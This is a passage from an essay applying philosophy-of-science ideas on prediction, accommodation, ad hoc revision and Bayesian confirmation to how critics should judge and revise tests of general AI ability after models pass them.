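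A critic who has proposed bad criteria may still be right about the model. Some people can tell a forged painting from a real one but can't state a rule for doing so that has no exceptions. The law exam's failure as a test is a reason to distrust the critic's next test, but a much weaker reason to think the model is general. An enthusiast who declares that any system with a gold medal in mathematics must be general, and then has to explain why a medal-winning system can't do simple office work, has also made a bad call, and their next declaration deserves more doubt.

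## When fitting a claim to known results does no harm

A result can support a claim even if the claim's author built it to fit that result. The case for early commitment might lead someone to deny this and adopt what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the null support thesis, which holds that such a result never supports the claim. If the thesis were true, an AGI criterion would gain no support from correctly sorting the systems its author had used to design it, and a critic who revised a criterion after a machine passed would have to start again with no evidence. The reasons the thesis fails help to separate harmless revisions from bad ones.

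### The null support thesis

The philosopher Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that if scientists use known facts to construct a hypothesis, its fit with those facts is no evidence for it, because "these facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its result. The experiment could have produced different data, which would have refuted the hypothesis. Whether the actual data conflict with the hypothesis doesn't depend on what its author had in mind.

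Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, gave a counterexample with an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 600 of the draws are black. The obvious hypothesis is that about 60% of the tickets are black, say between 57% and 63%. This hypothesis was chosen to fit the draws, and the draws still support it very well. Opinion pollsters reason in the same way. The inference assumes that every draw has the same chance of being black. If the person drawing could see the tickets and preferred black ones, the 600 black draws would be poor evidence about the urn.

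Dellsén points out that the null support thesis has an absurd consequence. Suppose a theory has correctly predicted 100 results, and a scientist then modifies it to fit one more while keeping its fit with the rest. The thesis implies that the new version has no support, because the scientist designed it to fit all 101 results, and that the old version keeps the support of its 100 successes, although it fits one fewer result.

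The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo found the ambiguity that makes Giere's argument tempting. In the earlier example, a class's average mark is calculated from the marks themselves, so it will fit them whatever they are. Giere needs the average to fit the marks whether or not it is true, but a false claim about the average would conflict with them. Mayo would ask instead whether the claim has passed a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. The average has passed the most severe test possible, even though it was calculated from the data. Mayo (2014) argues more generally that the severity of the test should decide whether scientists may use the same data twice.

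A criminal case in Mayo's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) works in the same way. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, investigators found an identification number on a piece of the wrecked van and traced the man who had rented it. They had not suspected him before they found the piece, but it was strong evidence against him because the number would hardly have led to that rental if a different van had carried the bomb. Similarly, a researcher might investigate a surprising pass and find the test's answers in the model's training data. The pass prompted the suspicion, but the answers would be unlikely to turn up there if the suspicion were false.

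Mayo also defends astronomers who threw out an awkward result from the 1919 eclipse. They had photographed stars near the sun to test Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend the stars' light. One of the three sets of results didn't match his prediction, and they rejected it on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks the evidence of damage justified this, while another philosopher, Hudson, argues that there was reason to doubt that evidence. Their disagreement is about the mirror, and critics who reject a test after an AI passes it should expect a similar argument about the test.

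### Searching until something fits

Mayo does object to one way of building a claim from data. In 1959 the statistician Leslie Kish described a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting and adjustment to school. The researchers found several strong correlations, but they had checked so many pairs that some would probably have seemed related by chance. If researchers check 100 unrelated pairs and accept any correlation that chance would produce 5% of the time, they should expect about five false findings. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is above 99%.

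Someone who calculates an average has only one answer to report, but someone who searches hundreds of correlations can choose among them. The search would probably have produced some impressive claim even if no infant experience affected any later trait, so the claim has not passed a severe test. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo uses different standards for the two cases, judging the average by whether that particular claim could fit if it were false, and the correlations by how often the whole search would mislead. Mayo (2008) replied that both standards express a single idea of severity. Even if they are separate, a reader of a fitted claim needs to know how many other claims its author tried.

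Suppose a model succeeds at 98% of the tasks that any adult can do. A critic who tries 200 of them should find about four failures, and could then claim that those four tasks are the real test of intelligence. ARC Prize's criterion, which requires that people can find no tasks that are easy for them but that the model fails, has the same problem. A long enough search will find failures in any imperfect system, including a person.

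### Unequal priors, free parameters and arbitrary conjunctions

Howson agreed with Keynes that the timing of a claim adds nothing to its support, and he used prior probabilities to explain why it seems to. Suppose two rival theories each have a prior of 10%. The first implies a certain result. The second leaves open a number with five equally likely values, only one of which implies the result. Its author looks at the result and fills in that value. The completed theory had a prior of only 2%, because it was one of five equally likely versions of the second theory. Both theories now imply the result, so it raises their probabilities by the same factor, and the first remains five times as probable. It had that advantage before anyone saw the result, although the advantage can look like a reward for predicting it.

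A criterion for AGI can also include a number that is left open at first. Suppose a critic proposes that a general system can learn an unfamiliar game within N hours. If the critic picks N after seeing how long current models take, the finished criterion deserves only the prior probability of that particular N. An independent reason for the number, such as the time a typical adult needs, would raise that probability, whether the critic gives the reason before or after a model passes.

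John Worrall's account explains which part of a theory such data support. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits, it makes a pattern of bright and dark bands, and physicists can calculate the light's wavelength from their spacing. Worrall calls the wavelength a free parameter because the core claim, that light is a wave, leaves it open. Once the bands have been used to fix the wavelength, they support the completed theory only if other evidence supports the core claim. They do not support the core claim itself. But the completed theory also implies a certain pattern for a single slit, and if that pattern appears, it supports the whole theory even without other evidence for the core claim.

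Evidence can give this unconditional support even if everyone has known it for centuries. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards when seen from the Earth. This follows directly from Copernicus's view that the planets orbit the sun, because the Earth periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had to add adjustable smaller circles to the planets' paths to get the same effect. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), Worrall denies that the order in which theory and evidence arrive matters. He argues that Maher's account, which uses the coin-toss example, is a less well-formulated version of his own.

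On Worrall's account, if a critic sets N so that adults pass and current models fail, those results don't support the core claim that learning speed separates general systems from others. A suitable cut-off for energy use might also separate the two groups. The core claim would gain support if the criterion, with N fixed, correctly classified systems the critic had not used to choose N, such as decades-old programs or future models.

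Marc Lange reached a related conclusion by changing Maher's example. Suppose the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. One person predicted them and another read them back afterward, and both expect the pattern to continue. We now trust the two about equally. Lange's explanation is that a list of random-looking tosses seems to be an *arbitrary conjunction*, a set of claims in which support for one gives no support to the rest, such as "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number." A successful predictor gives us reason to think that something connects the random-looking tosses, but the connection between the alternating tosses is already obvious.

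Lange thinks people who fit theories to known evidence tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. For example, a critic might require an AGI to learn new games quickly, label a drawing of a possum and run on as little power as a brain. Evidence that the first ability accompanies general intelligence would have no bearing on the other two requirements. If the critic instead required an AGI to learn new games, tools and languages quickly, evidence for one requirement would give some support to the others.

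### Three ways of being ad hoc

In ordinary English, a change is ad hoc if someone makes it to deal with a particular problem, and there is nothing wrong with that. Karl Popper added that an ad hoc hypothesis can't be tested independently of the difficulty it explains. Elie Zahar then distinguished three kinds of ad hocness, the first of which is close to Popper's. The example in the table is a critic who once claimed that only a general system could pass a law exam, which a language model has just passed.

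| Kind | Fault | Revised criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc 1 | It has no new testable consequences | Passing shows generality, except in a language model |
| Ad hoc 2 | It has new consequences, but nobody has confirmed any of them | Passing shows generality only if the exam was written after the model's training ended |
| Ad hoc 3 | It does not fit the spirit of the larger view | A critic who has always judged by behaviour alone now also requires a biological brain |

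The second fault is the least serious because testing can remove it. If the model passed by remembering old questions, it should do much worse on a new exam. If it does, that would confirm the critic's diagnosis, while a second pass would be a reason to abandon it. In physics, Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay. He was right, though his proposal could fairly have been called ad hoc in Zahar's second sense until physicists detected a neutrino in 1956.

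The first fault is more serious, since an exception for language models adds nothing new to check. The third is partly a matter of judgement, because people disagree about what fits the spirit of a view. Some philosophers reserve "ad hoc" for a patch that covers up a deep problem in a theory, so calling a patch ad hoc is a way of criticising the theory more than the patch. If critics have to exempt every new kind of system that passes their tests, the fault probably lies in their idea of intelligence.

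### Overfitting and the Akaike score

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the random errors in the data as well as the real pattern. A very wavy curve can pass through every point on a graph and still predict the next point badly. Hitchcock and Sober measure this risk with a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1973:

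> Akaike score = log-likelihood − k

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the known data. It is zero for a perfect fit and more negative for worse fits. The model has k adjustable parameters. Akaike showed that, under certain assumptions, the score is an unbiased estimate of how accurately the model will predict new data of the same kind.

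Suppose researchers have judged which of 20 known systems are general, without using either of two proposed criteria. The first criterion has one clause, with an adjustable cut-off for learning speed. The second has five clauses, each with its own cut-off, and its author has tailored them to the 20 systems. Each criterion gives a probability that a system is general.

> One clause: −6 − 1 = −7
> Five clauses: −3 − 5 = −8

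The five-clause criterion fits the 20 known verdicts better, making them about 20 times as probable as the one-clause criterion does, or roughly 86% per system on average against 74%. But its penalty for extra clauses is larger, so the one-clause criterion is expected to do slightly better on new systems. A close enough fit can justify extra clauses. With a log-likelihood of −1, the five-clause criterion would have scored −6 and beaten the one-clause criterion.

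The formula doesn't include dates, so anyone who can calculate both scores doesn't need to know which criterion came first. Hitchcock and Sober use two imaginary scientists to explain when the timing would still help. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building hers. If the two propose the same theory, its history is irrelevant. But if outsiders don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's successful predictions are a sign that she didn't overfit, and outsiders have no such sign for Annie.

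The example makes the comparison look more exact than it would be in practice. Twenty systems are few for a method that works best with large samples, and future AI systems may differ in kind from the known ones. The penalty also doesn't account for how many criteria the critic tried. If a critic tries 50 one-clause criteria and publishes the one that fits best, that criterion still has a k of 1, although the search gave the critic almost as much freedom to overfit as extra clauses would. This is Kish's problem again, and readers cannot detect it from the score unless the critic also reports the 49 rejected criteria.

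### Tests built from questions that models fail

Test builders also select on known results when they keep only the questions that current models get wrong. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) say they created Humanity's Last Exam because models had passed 90% on popular benchmarks. According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the builders removed any question that an AI answered correctly during testing. This ensured that the models they tested would start with low scores. Later models did much better. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3, and GPT-6 Astra has since beaten that.

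Later models are more capable, but choosing questions that earlier models failed also makes a rise in scores likely. The earlier models failed some of those questions through bad luck or a weakness peculiar to them, which a later model may not share. Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, sets out the mathematics of selection for a researcher who wants a good idea. Suppose there are 100 ideas, and their true quality and the error in measuring it each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the idea that measures best will have a measured quality of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. The researcher will badly overestimate the idea but still do far better than by choosing at random, which would give an average quality of 0.

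Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, concludes that theorising after seeing the data is usually the best way to find good ideas, at least in fields with plenty of data and well-developed theories. One of his examples is tuning language models to do well on benchmarks, which inflates their scores but also improves their performance elsewhere. Similarly, a test built from failures is good for finding a model's weaknesses, though it gives a biased measure of how large they are overall.

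Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a milder filter in *Humanity's First Exam*. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate question four times on each of five models, and kept it only if a model got it wrong at least once. If every model had a 95% chance of answering correctly on each try, and the tries were independent, the question would still have had a 64% chance of being kept. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models failed. The final test has 136 families of four related questions. Its strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

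| Developer | Model used in the filter | Single try | All 16 correct | Later model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 51.7% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6% | 43.6% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3% | 36.9% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Anyone who took the first scores as evidence of a lasting gap between AI and people would have been overestimating that gap within months. The table does not show how much of the rise is due to selection, because the later models are also better. One comparison suggests the effect of selection may be small. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was used in the filter, scored 18.3% on the strict measure, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which was not, scored 18.6%. But both models are weak and fail many questions anyway, so filtering would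 probably affect their scores less than a strong model's.

Kelly and colleagues also selected for questions that people could answer. Individual human raters answered 80.3% of the 315 original questions correctly. The researchers then dropped questions that fewer than three of four raters had solved, along with others that were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Human accuracy on the remaining 136 was 90.8%. Removing questions that were hard for people, as well as those that were easy for models, widened the apparent gap between the two. Even so, the best models scored above 90.8% on a single try.

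The models' remaining inconsistency may not set them apart from people either. The raters worked without tools and had one try at only one question from each family, so there is no human score on the strict measure. If people made independent slips at the raters' rate, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. They would probably do better, since someone who can count the mugs in one picture can usually count them in the next. Until someone tests people in the same way, the strict score can show only how far models fall short of perfection, not of human performance.

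Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions to expose blind spots and did not sample everyday requests. That makes their test useful to developers who want to fix them. It would mislead a critic who took the gap between models and people on this test as the overall distance to human ability. Once models closed that gap, the critic could build another test from the new models' mistakes, and could repeat this for as long as models made any. Each new test would seem to show that AI was still well behind. A fairer estimate of the distance would come from questions drawn at random from a defined set of ordinary tasks before anyone had tried them on a model.

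Kelly and colleagues also say that they expect the standard to rise. They call the reliability floor "a moving target" that will eventually include tasks that are difficult for humans. Because they announced this in advance, nobody can fairly accuse them of raising the standard to deny a model credit. But a standard that rises with the models cannot be a fixed criterion for human-level ability.

### When the later claim is the safer one

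Dellsén's argument that predictors have a motive to tamper with their data depends on how common tampering is. He cites a review of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had. He also describes the case of Gregor Mendel, whose theory of inheritance predicted three yellow peas for every green one and who reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that someone, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of the data to match Mendel's expectations. If another person had counted the peas before Mendel had a theory, Fisher would have had no reason to suspect this.

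Dellsén calculates the effect with a rule for uncertain evidence that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed. The rule averages a claim's probability if the data are accurate and its probability if they aren't, weighting each by how likely that case is. Suppose a claim would be 80% probable if the data were accurate and 20% if they were not. An observer who is 95% sure of the data should give the claim a probability of 77%, and one who is only 80% sure should give it 68%.

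Dellsén thinks that in most cases, making a claim before the results are known and making it afterward each have advantages, and that there is no general way to say which are larger. The later claim is clearly better when we already know how reliable its author's method is but cannot check the data. We would then learn nothing more about the author from a successful prediction, and we would still worry that the data had been tampered with. A late criterion for AGI also removes the worry that a developer trained narrowly for the test, since nobody could have prepared a model released in 2025 for a criterion invented in 2026.

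Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, weighs the faults of accommodation, including overfitting, fudging and searching for correlations, against those of prediction. He finds that the faults of accommodation are real but give no general reason to prefer prediction. Where prediction does have an advantage, he thinks it is modest, and that a theory can often offset that advantage by accommodating more evidence. He would look at the theory itself, including how much it covers and how specific its consequences are. Like Keynes's advice, this works best where people can examine the reasons fully.

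### Marks of a sound revision

Someone who proposes a new criterion after a machine has passed the old one is in a stronger position the more of these conditions the proposal meets:

- **A reason that does not depend on the verdict.** The critic can point to a flaw in the old test that would persuade someone with no opinion about the machine that passed.
- **New consequences.** The revised criterion implies something that people can check, and the critic says what result would count against it.
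- **Few adjustable parts.** Each clause and cut-off has a purpose other than excluding the latest system, and evidence for one clause lends some support to the rest.
- **An open search.** The critic reports the tasks and criteria that they tried and dropped, and how they chose the questions.
- **Success on unused cases.** The criterion gives the right verdict on systems, old or new, that the critic did not use to design it.
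- **Earlier successes.** The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that a theory is worth rescuing only if it already has an impressive record. Critics who have been right about what machines would and would not be able to do have more claim to a second attempt than those who have been wrong each time.

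## How a passed test should change belief: a Bayesian treatment

A critic with a good reason to replace a test still has to decide how much the pass should change their opinion of the system. Anyone who expected the system to fail probably believed both that it lacks general ability and that a system without general ability would fail this test. After a pass, at least one of these beliefs is likely to be wrong. Critics usually give up the belief about the test, while enthusiasts give up the belief about the system. Probability theory can't be used to decide which belief is wrong without further facts, but it limits how anyone can revise their confidence in each and still be consistent.

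### The Duhem problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis and other assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing outside the experiment is interfering. If the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but "where this error lies is just what [the experiment] does not tell us" (Duhem, quoted in Mayo, 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*).

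When a prediction fails, supporters of a hypothesis can always blame one of the other assumptions behind it, which philosophers call auxiliaries. Many psychologists regard this habit as a flaw in human reasoning, but Gershman (2019) points out that it can also lead to discoveries, as when astronomers explained the unexpected path of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet and then found Neptune.

In 1979 Jon Dorling proposed a Bayesian way to divide the blame, using an episode from the history of astronomy. Laplace had derived a slow speeding-up of the moon from Newton's theory, and scientists hailed the match with observation as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the match disappeared. Scientists kept Newton's theory anyway. They gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to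 matter. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, defends this reaction with estimates of what a scientist of the time would have believed:

> Before the result: Newton's theory 90% probable, the auxiliary 60%
> If both are true, the observed motion cannot occur
> If the theory is false and the auxiliary true, it has some small probability
> If the auxiliary is false, it is 50 times as probable as that, whether or not the theory is true
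> After the result: Newton's theory 89.7% probable, the auxiliary 0.3%

The theory's probability falls little because most of its rivals could not easily explain the motion either. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the probability a scientist gave to rival theories belonged to ones that would produce such a motion without help from something like tidal friction. Rejecting Newton's theory would therefore have explained very little, while rejecting the auxiliary explained the motion easily. He found that this difference matters more than which belief was stronger at the start. Even if the theory starts at 60% and the auxiliary at 90%, the theory falls only to 56%, while the auxiliary falls to 7%.

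A theory has no such protection when rival theories made the result likely. Dorling's example is Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Most rival theories predicted a rise, so when living standards rose, Marx's theory was damaged whichever auxiliary assumption his followers blamed. Critics of AI are in Marx's position, not Newton's, because they hold that the system isn't general, and a pass is likely if it is. When the system passes, they can put much of the blame for their failed prediction on the test, but not all of it.

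Mayo calls this "Dorling's homework problem", because the Bayesian already knows which verdict scientists reached and has to find probabilities that produce it. Swapping the theory and the auxiliary throughout the calculation would put the blame on the theory instead, so solving Duhem's problem still requires justifying the probabilities. Hartmann (2024), who thinks Bayesian methods help in analysing scientific reasoning, also doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos. The calculation is more useful before a test, when nobody knows which verdict the probabilities are supposed to produce.

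### Dividing the blame for a pass

Suppose a system passes a test of general ability. Let G stand for "the system is general" and V for "the test is valid", meaning that a system without general ability would almost certainly fail it. Before seeing the result, an observer gives G a probability of 10% and V a probability of 70%, and treats the two as independent. The observer expects a general system to pass 90% of the time, whether or not the test is valid. A system that isn't general would pass a valid test 2% of the time and an invalid one 50%.

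| Possibility | Before | Chance of a pass | Before × chance | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, test valid | 7% | 90% | 6.30% | 26.5% |
| General, test invalid | 3% | 90% | 2.70% | 11.4% |
| Not general, test valid | 63% | 2% | 1.26% | 5.3% |
| Not general, test invalid | 27% | 50% | 13.50% | 56.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 23.76% | 100% |

Each figure in the last column is the figure to its left divided by 23.76%. The first two rows add up to 38%, the new probability of G, and the first and third add up to 32%, the new probability of V. If the system had failed, the same method would have put G at 1.3% and V at 82%.

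Given these figures, the observer should now doubt both original beliefs. The most likely single explanation is that a system without general ability has passed a poor test. A critic who blames the test is still wrong to leave G at 10%, because it has nearly quadrupled, and an enthusiast is wrong to announce that the system is general when it probably isn't.

The two questions are also no longer independent. If the system is general, the pass is no reason to doubt the test, and V stays at 70%, but if it isn't general, V falls to about 9%. A critic who is sure that the system isn't general may therefore be quite sure that the test was bad, but can't use that conclusion as an argument against generality, because it already assumes that the system isn't general.

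In 2001, Michael Strevens proposed a Bayesian solution that needs fewer figures than Dorling's. He counted only the fact that the result refutes the theory and the auxiliary taken together, and ignored any other effect it might have on the probability of either. When the two are independent, the one that was more probable at the start always loses a smaller share of its probability. In the example, the refuted combination is "not general, test valid". Removing that row and keeping the other three in their original proportions gives G 27% and V 19%.

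Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplifying assumption is much stronger than it appears and oversimplifies the problem. The example supports their objection. Among the three remaining rows, a general system passes 90% of the time and one that isn't general only 50% of the time, so the pass favours G even with the impossible combination removed. Accounting for this difference raises the probability of G from 27% to 40%. The full calculation gives 38% because it also includes the small chance that a system without general ability passes a valid test. Strevens's method would be nearly right for a test so poor that a system without general ability passed it as often as a general one. A critic who thinks a test was that poor can use his method, but needs some evidence that it was.

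### A failure on a close variant

Suppose the observer now gives the system a variant of the test that requires the same ability but has different wording and details, and the system fails. A general system would fail this variant 10% of the time, and a system that isn't general would fail it 60% of the time.

> Odds on G after the pass: 0.38 to 0.62, or about 0.61
> Likelihood ratio of the failure: 0.10 ÷ 0.60 = 1/6
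> New odds on G: about 0.10, or a probability of 9%

V also falls, from 32% to 14%, even though the observer's figures for the variant don't involve V. The failure makes it more likely that the system isn't general, and a system that isn't general probably passed the first test only because the test was poor. If the system had passed the variant too, G would have risen to 58% and V would have recovered to 44%.

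Because of the separate failure, the critic can now say that the test was probably bad and that the system is no more likely to be general than it seemed at the start. The pass had already cast doubt on the test, but it had also raised the probability that the system was general, and only the failure brought that probability back down. Hofstadter had much more decisive evidence of the same kind, since Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. For the Turing test, the evidence was that the models' success fell sharply without a persona.

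The calculation assumes that the observer tried one variant. Suppose a critic tries 20 and reports only that the system failed "a variant". If the results are independent, even a general system would fail at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time, and a system that isn't general almost certainly would. The probability of G then falls only from 38% to 35%. As with Kish's correlations, the critic has to report how many variants they tried.

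### Conservation of expected evidence

The fail that didn't happen also limits what a critic can say about the pass. Before the test, G could turn out to be true along with a pass or along with a fail, and these two possibilities must add up to the prior:

> P(G) = P(G and pass) + P(G and fail)
> P(G) = P(G | pass) × P(pass) + P(G | fail) × P(fail)
> 10% = 37.9% × 0.238 + 1.3% × 0.762

The prior probability that a system is general is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, one after a pass and one after a fail, so it must lie between them. If a fail would have lowered the probability, a pass has to raise it. Anyone who would have cited a fail as evidence that the system isn't general must therefore count a pass as at least some evidence that it is.

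The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in the blog post *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier versions from the 1980s by Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen. Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. The accusers treated a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches try to seem virtuous. Spee noticed the contradiction because he had dealt with many trials, whereas someone who followed only one would have heard half of the argument.

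People who follow AI usually see only one result, a pass or a fail, and hear the critic's explanation of it. To find out whether the critic would have treated the opposite result as confirmation too, someone has to ask before the test.

The rule also constrains the size of the two changes. In the example, a pass raises G by 28 percentage points and a fail lowers it by 9, and the changes balance because a fail is about three times as likely. A critic who is confident that a system will fail can't gain much support for their view if it does, and must be prepared to change their mind a great deal if it passes. Suppose the critic would let a pass raise G only to 12%. With the same chance of a pass, a fail could then lower G only to 9.4%, so the critic should never have treated the test as important.

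Metodiev and colleagues point out that merely thinking about the possible results gives nobody new information, so it shouldn't change anyone's probabilities. If it does, the original figures were faulty or incomplete. A critic can apply this before the test by imagining that the system has passed. If the first reaction is "then the test must be easier than I thought", the critic should lower V at once. But lowering V from 70% to 30% raises the chance of a pass from 24% to 41%, so the critic can no longer predict a fail with much confidence.

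The rule applies to one person's beliefs about one fixed claim, so some apparent violations are harmless. Two critics don't break it if one cites a failed test and the other dismisses a passed one. Someone who changes what they mean by "general" doesn't break it either, but they should say that they are now discussing a different claim.

The details of a pass can also matter more than the pass itself. Dorling imagines a laboratory subject who claims extrasensory perception (ESP) and correctly guesses all of a thousand playing cards. Even believers in ESP admit that conditions are never perfect, so cheating explains a flawless score better than ESP does, and the result would damage their case. He thinks a result that is too good to be true usually loses its value as evidence without counting against the hypothesis. Suppose an exam's official answers include several mistakes, and a system reproduces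 all of them. The system has almost certainly seen the answers. A general system could copy them as easily as any other, so the observer should return the probability of G to about 10%, but has no reason to go lower.

### The sixth test after five bad ones

Suppose a critic has proposed five tests in turn, systems have passed all of them, and the critic has correctly judged each one invalid. The critic now proposes a sixth. An observer who had no idea at the start what share of this critic's tests would be valid, and so considered every share from 0% to 100% equally likely, can apply a formula that goes back to Laplace:

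> Chance that the next test is valid = (valid tests so far + 1) ÷ (tests so far + 2)
> = (0 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 1/7, or about 14%

Today's systems' failure on the sixth test may be only weak evidence for the critic's claim that they aren't general, because the test has only a one in seven chance of being valid. How weak depends on what was wrong with the first five tests. Suppose the bad tests measured something unrelated to generality, such as conversational style, so that general and non-general systems each passed them half the time. A fail on the sixth test then lowers G only from 10% to 8%. It would have lowered G to 3% if the observer had still thought the test 70% likely to be valid.

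The result is different if the five tests were bad because they were too easy, as in the worked example. Failing an easy test is still a bad sign, and lowers G from 10% to about 2%. But a pass would raise G only to 19%, compared with 38% for a test that was 70% likely to be valid. Most people assume that passing a new test would be impressive, so a critic with this record should warn them in advance that it wouldn't be.

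The figure of one in seven depends on the observer's starting assumptions. Metodiev and colleagues do the same calculation for an analyst who starts with two equally probable hypotheses: that the chance of a certain outcome is exactly one half, and that it could be anything. After five identical outcomes, the analyst gives a 20% chance that the sixth will be different. Applied to the critic's tests, this reasoning gives the sixth a 20% chance of being valid. Another observer might begin with as much confidence in the critic as seven valid tests out of ten would justify, and would still give the sixth test a 47% chance. The formula also treats all six tests as alike, so a critic who has found out why the others failed and designed the sixth to avoid the problem deserves a higher figure.

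The calculation also assumes that the critic was right about the first five tests. If one system passed all five and the critic could point to no separate failures, the passes would be strong evidence for G. With the pass rates from the worked example and the same prior over how many of the tests are valid, they would raise the probability of G from 10% to about 92%. The increase would be smaller if a single flaw, such as training on similar questions, had let the system pass all five. Usually, though, different systems passed the different tests. Deep Blue's success at chess and GPT-4.5's success in conversation don't show that any one system is general, although both count against the critic's record as a judge of tests.

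### Evidence that everyone already knows

Bayesians have difficulty assessing a pass that happened some time ago. The philosopher Clark Glymour noticed in 1980 that, under Bayes's rule, known facts seem unable to support any hypothesis. If someone is certain of a result E, its probability is 1 whether or not hypothesis H is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability of H doesn't change. Yet physicists think that Mercury's odd motion, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein, strongly supports general relativity. *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2019) describes this "problem of old evidence" as still one of the most pressing difficulties for the Bayesian account of science.

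Anyone who asks today whether GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test is evidence of general ability faces the same difficulty, because they already know that it passed. The philosopher Eells sorted the problem into several kinds, including one in which the hypothesis came first and the evidence became known later. This kind is the easiest to handle because people had real opinions before the result. An observer who wrote down 10% for G and 70% for V before the test can still use those figures years later.

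Most people didn't write down their predictions before the test, but they can still use a method proposed by Colin Howson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested in 1984 that we measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis by using the probabilities we would have if we didn't know the evidence. A critic would ask, "If I had never heard that the system passed, how likely would I think a pass was, and how much would learning of one change my mind?"

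Eells objected that there may be no fact about what a person would have believed without the evidence. Some hypotheses would never have occurred to anyone without it, and in an extreme case, knowing the evidence might have saved the person's life, so without it they would have no beliefs at all. The first point applies to AI, because many recent definitions of AGI exist only because models passed earlier tests. It is hard to say how plausible their authors would have found them if the models had failed.

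*The 'old evidence' problem* (Howson 1991) argued that objections based on old evidence were easily dissolved, but Howson later gave up that solution. He wrote that a theory that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief "must be accounted a failure" as a logic of confirmation, in a passage quoted in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence*. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017) instead defends objective Bayesianism, which treats probability as a measure of how strongly one statement supports another, regardless of what anybody knows. On this view, Mercury's motion supports general relativity because the theory implies it and the only rival theory made it extremely unlikely. For a test, the corresponding questions are how often general systems would pass and how often other systems would, which people can investigate without reconstructing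 their past opinions.

Other philosophers stress that people can learn something new about an old result. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, argues that imagining scientists without the evidence can't explain how an insight raised their confidence when they had known the evidence all along. Eva and Hartmann hold that known evidence confirms a hypothesis when we become more confident that only this hypothesis can account for it. On this view, a pass could become better evidence for G long after the test. If researchers searched a model's training data and found none of the test's questions, they would rule out one of the other explanations without rerunning the test. If they found the questions, the old pass would become much weaker evidence.

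Anyone who uses Howson's earlier method also has to deal with hindsight. Mayo remarks that imagining how strongly one would have expected a result before seeing it is "no mean feat". In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed how the attempt goes wrong. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

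After a pass, the same bias would lead people to remember it as less surprising than it was. A critic who had been 70% sure of the test may sincerely recall having been only 30% sure, and so raise G to 22% when their original opinions required 38%. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake, recalling having been 90% sure and raising G to 60%. Both will have applied Bayes's rule correctly to a false memory, and neither will feel that they have moved the goalposts. Writing down even a rough figure before the test would prevent this. Where no such figure exists, someone who hasn't yet heard the result can give a less biased estimate than someone who has.

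### How far the verdict depends on the starting figures

Two honest observers can see the same pass and hold very different beliefs afterward. The next table uses the pass rates from the worked example and varies the two starting probabilities. Each cell gives the probabilities of G and V after a pass.

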